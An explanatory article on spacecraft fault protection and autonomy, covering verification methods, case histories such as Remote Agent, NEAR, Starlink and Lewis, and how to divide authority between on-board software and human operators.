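By then it was too late to redo the whole test programme. The team instead identified 25 moments at which the structure of a new plan would change and ran 88 tests at or around them. The tests exposed two more bugs and showed that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5 percent of possible start times, so the team prepared procedures for that case.

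Engineers can also test a random sample of conditions and estimate the failure rate. To show with 95 percent confidence that a response fails less than once in 1,000 uses, they need enough trials that a response with exactly that failure rate would have only a 5 percent chance of passing them all:

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

That requires about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the number required rises to about 4,740. InnoCube's network succeeded in all 13 manoeuvres, but a sample that small rules out only failure rates above about 21 percent.

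The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions in orbit. If the simulator uses the wrong moment of inertia, all 3,000 runs contain the same error. The result would also provide no evidence about hour-long turns if no trial included one.

### Checking every state of a model

Model checking replaces repeated tests with a search through every state that a simplified model of the system can reach. It is especially useful for software that runs several tasks at once. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 different orders, and a test run tries only one of them. But each task is always at one of 11 points, counting the start and the end, so together they have 121 combinations of positions. A model checker visits each combination once for each set of values that the variables can have there. If it finds a forbidden state, it prints the steps that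 lead to it. If it finishes without finding one, no run of the model can reach a forbidden state.

The number of states grows quickly with the number of tasks and variables, so engineers have to leave out details. The search can't find errors in the details they leave out.

COMPASS, a European set of tools for spacecraft models, applies this method to faults. Engineers describe how each part works normally and how it can fail. The software combines the two descriptions, can check whether a chosen set of faults leads to a feared event, and generates the fault trees and failure tables. Rosa and colleagues recommend COMPASS for designing and verifying FDIR functions.

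The AUTOGEF project added software that generates the detection and recovery logic itself. Engineers specify what the spacecraft can measure, which recovery actions it has and what it must achieve. The project tried this on a model of part of ESA's ExoMars orbiter. COMPASS can check the generated logic, but only against the model it was generated from. If the model has the wrong direction for a solar panel joint, the response will contain the same error and still pass the check.

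Event-B, another formal method, relies on proof instead of a search. Chaudemar, Castel and Seguin, in *FDIR Architectures for Autonomous Spacecraft*, use it to show that a single fault cannot take away a function that has a main unit and a spare. In simplified form, they require this statement to be true at all times:

the function is available ⇔ faults in the main unit + faults in the spare ≤ 1

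The engineer has to prove that the statement is true at the start and that no event can make it false. At the start, there are no faults and the function is available. After one fault, the sum is 1, so the model has to keep the function available. After a fault in each unit, the sum is 2 and the model has to record the function as lost. Chaudemar and colleagues then add the switch to the spare, and after that the flow of correct or faulty data. At each step, they verify that the more detailed model still has the property.

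The proof assumes that the units have no fault in common, so it does not cover a programming error that both share.

### Remote Agent's timing error

Remote Agent had three main parts. A planner worked out what the spacecraft should do, Livingstone diagnosed faults, and a program called the Executive carried out the plan by running many tasks at once. In April and May 1997, two years before the flight, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center examined part of the Executive with a model checker called SPIN. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, reports what they found.

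The examined code kept tasks from interfering with each other. A task that needed the camera on locked that condition so that no other task could switch the camera off. A background task checked for locked conditions that were no longer true. If the camera failed, the background task had to interrupt every task that depended on the camera.

The researchers condensed about 3,000 lines of code into a 500-line model by hand, which took 12 person-weeks. SPIN needed no more than 20 seconds for a typical search of up to 200,000 states. They checked two properties: a task must release all its locks before it ends, and every task that relies on a broken condition must stop. They found five errors. One violated the first property, three violated the second, and one only wasted time. The developers agreed that testing would probably not have found them.

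One of these errors could leave the background task asleep when it was needed:

1. The task checks all the locked conditions and finds nothing wrong.
2. It looks at a counter of recent events, sees no change and decides to sleep until the next event.
3. Before it falls asleep, the camera fails and the software sends a wake-up signal.
4. The task falls asleep. The signal has already passed, so the task doesn't learn of the failure.

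The error appears only if the failure happens in the brief gap between the decision and the sleep. The researchers suggested closing the gap with a critical section, which makes the check and the sleep a single step that no other task can interrupt.

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on 17 May 1999, at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time. The original schedule began with a 12-hour trial that used neither the on-board planner nor the ion engine. But on 6 May, Deep Space 1 had entered a safe state after an unrelated anomaly. Recovery took about a week, and the project reserved another week to prepare for an asteroid encounter, so the team skipped the short trial and started with the full two-day test.

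The planner soon behaved differently than it had on the ground. The spacecraft's file of asteroid targets differed from the one used in ground tests, so the planner had a slightly different problem to solve, which it did. When the flight test simulated a camera switch stuck in the "on" position, Remote Agent made a new plan that left the camera on.

At about 7 a.m. the next day, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not commanded the ion engine to stop. Two of the Executive's tasks were waiting for each other. One had missed a signal in the same kind of gap that SPIN had found in 1997, and the other would not send a new signal until the first responded. The spacecraft was healthy, and the team ended the experiment after collecting information about the fault. By then the experiment had achieved about 70 percent of its objectives.

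The team found the cause that afternoon. The error had not occurred in thousands of opportunities on the ground, including over 300 hours of testing on JPL's flight system testbed. The programmers quickly wrote a correction, but the project declined to send it because nobody had tested it enough and the error was unlikely to recur. A review board had been similarly cautious before the flight, rejecting 6 of the last 10 proposed changes to the software. On Friday, the uncorrected software ran a new six-hour scenario and met the remaining objectives.

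A separate group at Ames then tried to find the error without being told where it was. Some members picked out about 700 lines of suspicious code on Friday, and others turned the suspicious part into a model. By Sunday morning, their model checker had found the deadlock. Several members had recognised the pattern from 1997, so the result is weaker evidence that the group could have found an unfamiliar error as quickly.

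The 1997 analysis could not have found the error that later stopped Remote Agent, because programmers had not yet written the faulty code. Nobody repeated the analysis on the new code, since the study was meant to try out the method, not to approve the software. Formal checks therefore have to be repeated whenever the code changes, and when a check exposes an error, programmers should search the rest of the software for the same pattern. Testing also missed the error, but the failure did not endanger the mission because the team had designed Remote Agent so that a single command could switch it off.

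Other missions have used formal methods since then. According to the University of Oregon's *UO Research Protects Space Vessel* (2005), a team used a formal process to verify the fault protection of Deep Impact, a NASA probe that struck a comet. *Mars Code* (2014) describes using model checking to look for similar timing errors in a Mars rover's software.

### Proofs written by AI

The labour required has been the main obstacle to formal verification. The 12 person-weeks of modelling in 1997 covered only part of one program, and a full proof of the actual code of seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

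AI has sharply reduced the effort that formal verification takes. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that the language model Claude had written proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) adds that the work exposed bugs that had gone undetected for years. A computer can check every step of such a proof, so engineers do not have to trust the language model's reasoning, though they still have to make sure that it proved the statement they need.

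The proofs cover 239 starting points for test programs that use the libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that these programs finish without crashing or misusing memory, for inputs under 64 megabytes and within a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. Similar proofs could rule out many crashes in flight software. But the test programs run one task at a time, so these proofs would not have covered an error like Remote Agent's, which requires at least two tasks running at once.

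A proof about code also leaves out much of what makes an automatic response safe. For example, a monitor might restart the computer after three voltage readings above a limit.

| Statement | Can a proof about the code establish it? | What else the engineers need |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor never crashes | Yes | A processor that behaves like the model |
| Three high readings in a row always cause a restart | Yes | A precise definition of "high" |
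| The voltage reading is correct | No | Calibration or a second sensor |
| The limit suits this power supply | No | A comparison with the supply's real behaviour |
| A restart will help | No | A model or test of the whole spacecraft |

Lunar Trailblazer's over-voltage limit was too low, so even verified code would have restarted a healthy computer. Engineers can still check some settings automatically if they know a rule that the settings must obey. For example, a thruster's opening time can't be negative. A tool that enforced this rule would have rejected Hitomi's faulty table without AI or a formal proof, but it would not have rejected a table of positive but wrong numbers.

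### Staged trials of authority

Testing in orbit removes the doubt about whether a simulator is realistic, but it puts a real spacecraft at risk. Hobbs and colleagues call the result a "trust gap", in which operators won't trust autonomous software without extensive testing and won't allow extensive testing of software they don't trust. Their framework tests the software in simple simulations, then in detailed ones, then on the flight processor, on flight hardware and finally in orbit. Laboratory robots can be added before flight, mainly to test cameras and other sensors.

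They applied the framework to a neural network that chose pointing directions for a CubeSat, apparently in the same flight that AFRL announced in July 2026. The network had to point a sensor at a target while keeping it at least 45 degrees from the Sun. The satellite's ordinary attitude control carried out the turns. Before launch, the team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests with the flight processor, and eight with a copy of the satellite's attitude control board.

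The processor tests justified the extra stage by revealing that the network was sending new directions before the satellite had settled from the previous turn, and that the calculation of those directions contained an error. In orbit, the satellite's attitude mostly stayed within 5 degrees of the simulations when the team compared them after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting state. Nobody could know that state exactly before the flight, so the simulations could predict only general behaviour in advance.

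As the Sun approached the target, the network turned the sensor away. After about 1,250 seconds, the sensor was more than 30 degrees off target and no longer met the pointing requirement, but it still avoided pointing at the Sun. The watchdog's estimate of the network's performance had started to fall at about 900 seconds, almost six minutes earlier, which is a useful warning time. But the watchdog's training data included similar situations, so this result does not show that it would recognise an unfamiliar one.

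The case study offers much less evidence for fault recovery. Hobbs and colleagues had not yet injected faults into the hardware tests, and they left the results for the safety guardrails to a later paper. Even if all eight hardware tests had succeeded, they would have ruled out only failure rates above about 31 percent.

Projects can also increase the software's authority step by step:

- **Shadow mode.** The software only records its decisions, as the guardrails on AFRL's CubeSat did.
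- **Limited trials.** The software acts for a short time or with only some of its functions, while operators can stop it. Remote Agent's 12-hour trial would have been of this kind.
- **Unsupervised trials.** The software acts without anyone watching, within limits on time and movement. InnoCube's 15-minute experiments reached this stage.
- **Routine use.** The software can act at any time, including during a real emergency.

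Shadow mode has the same weakness as recorded telemetry, so a response can look sensible for months and still fail on its second step. Limited trials can reveal such failures, but real faults rarely occur during them. The Remote Agent team therefore simulated faults during the flight, including a stuck thruster valve and a communication failure on the data bus. The software had to diagnose and work around these faults while the hardware remained healthy.

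### Handbooks for fault recovery and machine learning

ESA's main guide to this work is the FDIR handbook from SAVOIR, a European group that develops common approaches to spacecraft electronics and software. It collects good practice and lessons from past missions but has no binding requirements. Issue 2.0 came out at the end of 2019. In November 2024, Rosa and colleagues described issue 3.0 as "coming soon", although they had expected it by that September. ESA's document list marks the handbook as released but gives no issue number, so it is unclear whether issue 3.0 has replaced issue 2.0.

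The planned issue adjusts the process to the mission's class. ESA's classes run from I to V, and classes IV and V include missions with small budgets or an educational purpose.

| Class | Recommended process |
|---|---|
| I, II and III | All steps, numbered 0 to 6, with the proposed reviews |
| IV | Steps 0 and 1 are optional; steps 3 and 4 can be merged |
| V | As for class IV, and step 6 is optional too |

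A student project can't afford the analysis that a flagship mission needs, so a lighter process is reasonable. But Rosa and colleagues note that CubeSats often fail early and that their power and communication systems are common causes. Failures in these systems can prevent operators from fixing other problems, so even a cheap mission has good reason to test its automatic responses to them thoroughly.

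The handbook's working group postponed its material on AI. In 2023, Fontana and colleagues reported a lack of information and found no literature on AI-based FDIR in orbit. A year later, the group was still waiting for delayed research. The pointing flights of 2025 and 2026 have not filled this gap.

ECSS covers machine learning in a separate handbook, ECSS-E-HB-40-02A, published in November 2024. Like other ECSS handbooks, it offers guidance and sets no requirements. A customer who wants fault injection on flight hardware, or evidence that a neural network can handle unfamiliar faults, therefore has to require it in the contract.

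## Deciding which actions need human approval

A contract can also state which actions a spacecraft may take without human approval. An obvious rule is to require approval for any irreversible action, but it is often unclear which actions are irreversible.

### What operators can undo

| Action | Can operators undo it? | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to a spare unit | Usually | The first unit still works, and the switch can move back |
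| Changing attitude | Usually | Enough power, a working radio, and wheels or thrusters that can turn the spacecraft |
| Spending propellant | No | The harm depends on how much is left |
| Firing a release device | No | |
| Overwriting the only good software copy | Only by uploading another | A working receiver and enough software to accept the upload |
| Permanently disconnecting a battery | No | |
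| Starting re-entry | For a while | Height, propellant and a working spacecraft |

Some of these actions can be reversed only while the satellite has power and a working radio. For example, Lunar Trailblazer's operators could have turned its panels back to the Sun only before the battery ran down. If a satellite's battery will be flat before the next ground contact, turning away from the Sun is irreversible in practice.

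A satellite's descent to re-entry can take long enough for operators to reverse the decision to deorbit it. SpaceX (2026) reports in a regulatory filing that one of its Starlink internet satellites began its descent on 2 December 2025 and re-entered 68 days later, on 8 February. For part of that time, a healthy satellite could in principle have climbed again.

Thruster firings are hard to classify because the harm accumulates. Each pulse uses very little propellant, so a rule applied to each command separately would allow all of them, even though thousands of pulses can use enough propellant to end a mission.

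### The case for approval and the case against delay

One reason to require approval from ground operators is that the diagnosis may be wrong. In the earlier battery example, the probability of a shorted cell was still under 2 percent after a low-voltage alarm. Software that permanently disconnected the battery on that evidence would be wrong about 98 times in 100.

Waiting also lets operators act later. If they leave the battery connected today, they can still disconnect it tomorrow, perhaps with better telemetry. They may also have information that the spacecraft lacks. The STEREO team knew that its long silence was planned, and an operator might remember that a sister satellite's sensor gave the same false reading last month.

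The strongest objection to requiring human approval is that delay can also cause irreversible harm. SpaceX's *Stargaze*, a page about the company's tracking system, describes a case from late 2025. A Starlink satellite was due to pass about 9,000 metres from another company's satellite. Five hours before the pass, the other satellite manoeuvred, which cut the predicted distance to about 60 metres. The Starlink satellite responded within an hour of the manoeuvre being detected. SpaceX says the response might have failed if it had needed human approval.

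This example is weaker than it sounds, because an operator on duty could probably have approved the manoeuvre in the remaining four hours. The argument is much stronger when only minutes remain, as when a thruster is stuck or a spacecraft is drifting towards a nearby object. The *SAVOIR FDIR handbook* (Radu, Girouart and Rosa, 2024) recommends that a spacecraft approaching an uncooperative object, such as a dead satellite, be able to respond to faults without help from the ground. The spacecraft's avoidance manoeuvre should prevent a collision for a set number of days, giving people time to decide what to do next.

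### A simple rule for acting or waiting

Suppose a spacecraft has detected a fault and could respond with an irreversible action. The choice depends on five numbers:

- e is the chance of a wrong irreversible action if the spacecraft decides.
- h is the chance of a wrong irreversible action if the ground decides.
- I is the cost of a wrong irreversible action.
- q is the chance of losing the mission while waiting for the ground.
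- L is the cost of losing the mission.

Acting at once has an expected loss of eI. Waiting has an expected loss of about qL + hI. Acting at once is therefore better when

eI < qL + hI, or q > (e − h) × I / L

If e is 5 percent, h is 1 percent and the two losses are equal, the threshold for q is 4 percent. This ignores the fact that the ground can decide only if the spacecraft survives the wait, but including it raises the threshold only to 4.04 percent, so it matters much less than the values of e, h and the two losses.

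| e | h | Cost of a wrong action | Act at once if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | Same as losing the mission | 4% |
| 5% | 1% | A tenth of losing the mission | 0.4% |
| 15% | 1% | Same as losing the mission | 14% |
| 5% | 5% | Same as losing the mission | 0% |

In the last row, the ground makes as many mistakes as the spacecraft, so waiting has no benefit.

The rule's main weakness is that nobody knows these numbers well. If a response was correct in all 20 realistic tests, its true error rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With h at 1 percent and equal losses, the threshold for q could then be anywhere from zero to 13 percent. Engineers know even less about h, which depends on whether competent operators are available at the time.

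The spacecraft's estimate of q also depends on the diagnosis, which may be wrong. If the alarm is false, waiting is harmless, but the software computes a high q because it treats the danger as real. Under the rule, the spacecraft then acts when it should wait. Calculating q more carefully from the same bad reading doesn't help, but independent measurements can reduce the problem.

The rule also offers only two choices and leaves out reversible actions that may give the ground time to respond. Suppose a satellite's battery will last two hours and the next contact is three hours away. Switching off the camera and other equipment would cut the load from 100 watts to 40, and the battery would then last five hours. That lowers q enough for the satellite to ask the ground before it does anything permanent.

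L may include losses to other people. A collision creates debris that threatens every satellite in similar orbits, so an operator that counts only its own losses will wait too long. The rule also doesn't determine who should be held accountable for a wrong action. Wang lists accountability among the questions that become more urgent as spacecraft become more autonomous.

The rule is therefore most useful when every plausible set of numbers gives the same answer. For example, the spacecraft should act on its own if the battery will certainly be flat before the next contact, but ask for human approval if nothing will get worse for a month.

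### Clementine's empty tank

Clementine was a US Defense Department probe that mapped the Moon in 1994. On 3 May, controllers fired its thrusters to send it towards the asteroid Geographos. Four days later, a computer problem used up all the propellant for attitude control and left the probe spinning at about 80 revolutions per minute, according to NASA. The probe could no longer visit the asteroid.

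*The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues, 1999) explains in a footnote how Clementine, an earlier spacecraft, failed. Its control processor held thrusters open for 11 minutes. Protection timers of 100 milliseconds should have prevented this, but they were part of the software and contained an undetected bug.

National Academies' *Mission Implementation*, a chapter of a 1997 review, reports that Clementine launched before its team had written and tested all the software. The computer crashed many times, and the operators were exhausted by the end of the lunar mapping. According to the review, this strain may have contributed to the loss. Managers later thought that another six to eight months of preparation would have been more realistic.

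Requiring human approval for large burns would not have saved the propellant, because neither a person nor a fault response had commanded its use. The computer malfunctioned while it controlled the valves. Separate hardware therefore has to enforce any limit on propellant use, so that the limit still works when the computer fails.

### NEAR's fifteen dumps

NASA's NEAR probe, built and operated by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, had such hardware. A circuit closed each thruster 20 or 40 milliseconds after a command opened it, so a longer firing needed a stream of new commands. The designers chose this circuit to prevent a repeat of Clementine's failure. NEAR still lost 29 kilograms of fuel in December 1998, about 18 percent of what it carried.

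The spacecraft was starting a 15-minute burn to meet the asteroid Eros. Hoffman and colleagues reconstruct what followed:

1. The main engine's start shook the spacecraft sideways. The shaking was normal, but it exceeded a limit that engineers had set too low, and the software stopped the burn within a fraction of a second.
2. The commands for an aborted burn should have returned steering from the thrusters to the reaction wheels, but that command was missing. The thrusters started a turn towards a safe attitude and left the spacecraft with too much spin for the wheels to stop it in time.
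3. The software prepared a momentum dump, in which thrusters remove the excess spin. After the first dump, the thrusters stayed powered for a few seconds. The software was still steering with them, so it fired them to turn back to the Sun. This added more spin and triggered a second dump.
4. A separate rule switched to the other attitude computer whenever a dump lasted more than 300 seconds. After five switches, the rule disabled itself.
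5. Eight more dumps followed over the next seven hours, the longest lasting more than 1,000 seconds. Most of the lost fuel probably went during this period.

The first computer switch restored steering by the reaction wheels, so the missing command does not explain the later dumps. The investigators ran 128 simulations, and the simulated spacecraft always recovered quickly unless they added another fault. Adding noise to the gyroscopes came closest to NEAR's real behaviour, but the noise had to be 7 to 10 times the level measured in flight after the recovery. Low voltage had switched off the data recorder and erased the records that might have shown the cause.

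NEAR was silent for 27 hours. When it regained contact, it was facing the Sun with a charged battery. *NEAR Spacecraft Flight System Performance* (Santo, 2002) reports that the spacecraft reached Eros 13 months late, with little or no spare fuel, and studied the asteroid from orbit for a year.

Asking for approval would have been difficult because the radio link failed 37 seconds after the aborted burn. Even with a working link, a signal took 20 minutes and 42 seconds each way, so an instant answer would have arrived more than 41 minutes after the request. If NEAR had needed permission for every thruster firing, it would have kept its fuel but might have been unable to stop an uncontrolled spin. Hoffman and colleagues credit NEAR's fault protection with preventing the battery from draining completely.

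The NEAR case is better evidence for a limit on total propellant use. NEAR's rule limited how often the computers could switch, a sensible protection against endless resets. But only that rule cut long dumps short, so once it disabled itself, the dumps could last much longer. The investigators call the system's failure to prevent this kind of fuel loss "a clear design flaw".

### Collision avoidance on Starlink

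Starlink satellites also use propellant without human approval. They made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres from December 2025 to May 2026, according to SpaceX's filing of 1 July 2026 with the US communications regulator. That is about 1,140 a day. If a person needed ten minutes to check each one, the work would fill about 24 eight-hour shifts every day.

The workload is also growing. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* gives 148,696 maneuvers for the previous six months, so the count rose by 39 percent in half a year. The constellation has grown, and de Selding noted in 2025, in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*, that SpaceX has also lowered the risk threshold at which its satellites move. The rise therefore doesn't mean that space became 39 percent more dangerous.

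As Newman describes this kind of automated manoeuvring, the spacecraft has an estimate of its position and of the uncertainty in it, and on-board software plans the change of orbit. A Starlink satellite now moves when the chance of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, or when certain distance criteria are met. SpaceX says the industry standard is 1 in 10,000. In 2019, staff at the satellite operator Planet stepped in at about that level of risk, according to Quartz's *How autonomous are SpaceX's Starlink satellites*.

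At SpaceX's threshold for manoeuvring, only about one in 3.3 million close approaches would end in a collision if neither satellite moved. Nearly every manoeuvre is therefore unnecessary in hindsight, so e is close to 100 percent. But a human looking at the same orbit predictions could not pick out the rare manoeuvre that prevents a collision, so h is about as high, and requiring approval would mostly add delay.

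An unnecessary manoeuvre also costs little compared with a collision, although SpaceX describes the total cost of its manoeuvres as considerable. Suppose one manoeuvre costs 100 dollars in propellant and lost service. At the threshold probability, it is worth making only if a collision would cost more than about 333 million dollars. A threshold this low makes most sense if the cost of a collision includes the debris and the harm to other satellites.

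The filing lists 22 cases in which a satellite failed to reduce the risk as intended. In 19 of them, the predictions for the other object were poor, inconsistent or late, and in the other three, a website outage delayed the warning. A human approver would have had the same bad data. But these cases are all missed manoeuvres. The filing doesn't count manoeuvres that increased the risk, so we can't tell from it how often the system does harm.

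Starlink differs from NEAR in ways that make automation safer. A normal avoidance manoeuvre ends after a planned change of orbit, whereas NEAR's dumps helped cause further dumps. SpaceX can also lose one satellite without losing the whole constellation. However, the filing's averages imply about 9,800 satellites, and an error in their shared software could affect many of them at once. *Instability of Self-Driving Satellite Mega-Constellation*, a 2024 paper, warns that automatic manoeuvres can become unstable and disrupt the constellation's network. People therefore still need to approve the software and its thresholds, even if they do not approve each manoeuvre.

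They also have to coordinate with other operators, which NASA says normally happens through calls or emails. *Automating Maneuvers*, also from NASA, warns that a spacecraft that moves without sharing its plan may collide with another. Two satellites could collide this way even if each manoeuvre was sensible on its own.

### Designs between full authority and none

Engineers can split an irreversible action into two commands. For a release device, an "arm" command connects the power and a "fire" command triggers the device. If only ground controllers can send the arm command, the spacecraft cannot release anything by itself. They can arm the device before a critical event and let the spacecraft choose the exact moment to fire.

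Suppose each of two commands has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring by mistake during a mission. If the mistakes are independent, both occur in one mission in a million. If the same faulty program sends both commands, the chance of both occurring may still be 1 in 1,000. Hardware can also make the commands less independent. Investigators traced the loss of NASA's WIRE spacecraft to a malfunction of its explosive devices and the misuse of a type of programmable chip. NEAR's thruster circuits contained chips of the same type, so Hoffman and colleagues had a specialist recheck them. The specialist found no flaw that could hold a thruster open.

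NEAR split control of thruster power in a similar way. The attitude software requested power, and a separate command processor switched it on. Both were automatic, so the split guarded against some malfunctions but not against a bad decision. The exchange between the two computers also took time, so the thrusters stayed powered after the first dump.

A propellant budget limits how much propellant one response may use. The software can estimate the amount used by adding up how long each thruster has been open. NEAR's dumps lasted about 7,910 seconds in all and used an average of 3.7 grams per second. At that rate, a budget of 10 kilograms would have stopped the dumps after about 45 minutes of firing and saved 19 kilograms. Like a count of past restarts, the running total has to survive restarts and computer switches.

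The designers must also decide what happens when the budget runs out. A spacecraft that stops firing may be left spinning with its solar panels facing away from the Sun, so part of the budget should be reserved for turning them back toward it. NEAR had two long pauses between dumps, one of about an hour and a half and one of more than two hours. Its panels seem to have received enough sunlight during both, so it might have survived a forced stop. LCROSS, a NASA probe that struck the Moon in 2009, could also have benefited from a budget. Andrews (2013) recalls in *Managing the Bad Day* that when operators regained its signal after a planned break, they found that a very large amount of propellant was gone.

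Authority can also be limited to one phase of the mission. After the anomaly, NEAR's engineers lowered the level of spin that triggered an immediate dump from 6 to 4 newton-metre-seconds, but only during burns. A temporary change like this is risky if it relies on a command to end it. The anomaly grew from this kind of mistake, because the thrusters' authority to steer should have ended with the burn, but the command to end it was missing. A safer design gives the authority an expiry time, and the spacecraft then returns to its normal settings unless someone has extended that time.

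Under a related principle, the spacecraft may switch to a simpler mode by itself, but only the ground may switch it back. NEAR's designers adopted this principle, yet a restarted attitude computer still tried to return control to the more complex flight computer. Hoffman and colleagues judged this too risky to correct on NEAR but recommended the correction for future missions.

### Giving the ground time to object

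With a veto, the spacecraft announces an action, waits for a set time and then acts unless ground controllers object. If the action needs approval instead, the spacecraft does not act when it hears nothing from them.

| Situation | Approval required | Veto possible |
|---|---|---|
| Operators agree | The spacecraft acts when the answer arrives | The spacecraft acts when the time runs out |
| Operators object | It does not act | It does not act |
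| The radio has failed or nobody answers | It does not act | It acts |

A veto therefore suits actions that become more urgent when nobody can help, such as facing the Sun or avoiding a collision, while approval suits actions the spacecraft can safely postpone. Either way, the announcement must include enough evidence for people to judge the action, including the readings that led to it.

The waiting time has to cover the signal's round trip and the time people need to decide. For NEAR, that would have been more than 61 minutes if operators had needed 20 minutes to decide, but the voltage fell low enough to switch off equipment after 59 minutes. In SpaceX's example with five hours' notice, a one-hour veto period would have fitted easily.

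Starlink gives other satellite operators a form of veto. Tesmanian, quoting a SpaceX presentation to the regulator, reports that a Starlink satellite takes responsibility for avoiding another satellite unless the other operator prefers to manoeuvre. SpaceX's 2026 filing describes another arrangement for satellites that cross Starlink's orbits, in which the crossing satellite has the first chance to move. If the risk remains near the time of closest approach, the Starlink satellite moves. This gives people time to act without making the satellites' safety depend on them.

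### Matching the limits to the actions

Delaying a momentum dump or collision avoidance maneuver can be dangerous, and each action uses few resources, so setting a budget and an expiry time is better than requiring approval for each one. A release device should need a separate arm command because a mistaken release can't be undone. If the release has to happen during a planned event, operators can arm the device beforehand.

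Overwriting the only good copy of the software is rarely urgent, so the spacecraft should wait for approval. Designers can often avoid the problem by keeping a second copy. Permanently disconnecting a battery may be urgent if a cell is overheating, but with a switch that can also reconnect the battery, the spacecraft could disconnect it immediately and let ground controllers decide whether to make the disconnection permanent.

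A decision to deorbit a satellite can usually wait weeks, but not indefinitely. SpaceX removes satellites based on long-term reliability forecasts, accepting that many would never have failed. If it waited for certainty, more satellites might break down before they could leave orbit under control. The 2026 filing lists four disposal failures with suspected hardware faults. The risk of waiting a month or a year is a good reason to act on a forecast, but it rarely justifies skipping a few days of human review.

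## How well people on the ground can supervise

A few days of human review help only if someone competent spends them looking at the evidence. When engineers say that people will supervise a spacecraft, they can mean three different jobs, each with its own requirements.

| | Approving each action | Watching, with power to intervene | Reviewing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | A two-way link before the action | A two-way link during the action | Any later contact |
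| Time | Enough for the signal's round trip and a decision | Enough to notice, decide and stop the action before it does harm | Enough to correct the fault before it recurs |
| Telemetry | The readings behind the proposal | Live readings | Stored records that survive the fault |
| Understanding | Enough to reject a wrong diagnosis | Enough to recognise trouble early and take over | Enough to reconstruct what the software did |
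| Staff | Someone to answer each request | Someone on duty whenever the software may act | Specialists in working hours |

Watching needs the most people. One post staffed around the clock takes 168 hours a week, more than four people on 40-hour weeks can cover, even before holidays and illness. *Human Factors for Space Operators* (2025), from the US research organisation MITRE, notes that the operators who prevent collisions in orbit have to keep such a continuous watch.

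Operators also have to respond before a fault does its damage. If a pass lasts 12 minutes and they need 5 minutes to notice a problem and 10 to decide what to do, contact ends before they can send a command. Later review can't prevent a single fatal action, but it can catch errors that lie dormant. Mars Global Surveyor carried corrupted settings for five months, which was enough time for even a slow review to find them.

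### The night nobody watched Lewis

Lewis was a small Earth observation satellite that TRW built for NASA under a programme meant to make missions faster and cheaper. It launched on 23 August 1997, and its operators lost contact three days later. The Lewis Spacecraft Mission Failure Investigation Board (1998) blamed a flawed safe mode, which led to the loss of the satellite because the operators relied on it and did not watch the satellite closely enough.

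A rigid object spins stably about the axis with its largest or smallest moment of inertia, but not about the one in between. Lewis's safe mode pointed this middle axis at the Sun, and the only gyroscope it used could not measure rotation around that axis. The board reconstructs the failure as follows:

1. The thrusters probably pushed slightly unevenly, and Lewis began to spin around the line to the Sun without sensing it.
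2. The spin spilled over into the other axes, so the thrusters fired more and more to correct it.
3. The software disabled a set of thrusters if they fired for more than 225 milliseconds in about a minute. It disabled the main set, switched to the spare processor and thrusters, and then disabled those too.
4. Lewis settled into a flat spin of about two turns a minute, with its solar panels nearly edge-on to the Sun.

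Lewis's designers added the thruster limit to save fuel and prevent an accidental spin, much as a propellant budget would have saved some of NEAR's fuel. But they gave the spacecraft no other way to face the Sun once it reached the limit.

TRW's engineers trusted safe mode to protect Lewis for 72 hours without help. Their simulation ran twice that long but left out uneven thrust, and the test with real hardware lasted only 100 minutes. Because of this trust, and to save money, TRW ran the mission with a single crew, even in the first days after launch.

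The crew had a clear warning on 25 August. Contact failed for two orbits, and when the crew regained it, Lewis was drifting out of control and had used 43 percent of its battery charge. The crew put Lewis into safe mode, watched it for four hours and left for the night without knowing the cause. They could have declared a spacecraft emergency and requested more ground station time and staff. The board calls their failure to see the significance of this and earlier warnings "the fatal flaw".

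Lewis then went unattended for about 12 hours. No ground station was available for the first seven. The spin began about four hours later, when stations could have picked up the signal but the crew had not come back. When the crew noticed the spin, the battery was 72 percent discharged, and by the next pass it was 82 percent discharged.

Each pass lasted about five minutes, so the crew had to improvise a rescue between passes. They sent commands for three one-second thruster pulses to slow the spin, but addressed the second and third incorrectly, so Lewis carried out only the first, and the crew never regained contact.

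TRW had written in a 1996 proposal that its engineers would "perform shift operations" during the first month, but NASA's managers did not learn until after the loss that there was only one shift. The ground crew also had no training simulator, and nobody could review what had happened during launch because the data recorder would not play back.

A night crew would probably have noticed the spin while the battery still held much more charge. They might not have been able to stop it, because nobody on the team knew that safe mode was unstable. Lunar Trailblazer's exhausted operators lost their spacecraft 28 years later even though they were at their consoles.

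### Approving a wrong diagnosis

Trained people who are present may still approve a mistake. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports the most relevant experiment, in which 56 engineering students looked after a space capsule's simulated life-support system. When valves leaked or stuck, or sensors failed, the students had to identify the fault and order the right repair.

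One group of 14 students worked without help. Three other groups of 14 had an automated aid, which diagnosed 18 faults correctly and the 19th incorrectly. All the students with an aid had heard beforehand that it could fail and that they should check its diagnoses.

| Group | What the aid did | Students who got the last fault wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | Nothing | 1 of 14 |
| Diagnosis | Named the fault | 6 of 14 |
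| Diagnosis and advice | Also listed the steps to take | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and action | Also carried out the steps if the student confirmed | 5 of 14 |

The last aid worked like a spacecraft that waits for approval, and more than a third of the students supervising it approved the wrong diagnosis. The groups are too small to rank the three aids, but across all three, 18 of 42 students (43 percent) followed the error, compared with 7 percent of students who had no aid.

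Requiring operators to look at the evidence before they approve may not be enough to catch errors. Of the 18 misled students, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong, so a log of their clicks would have shown a complete check. They spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the error.

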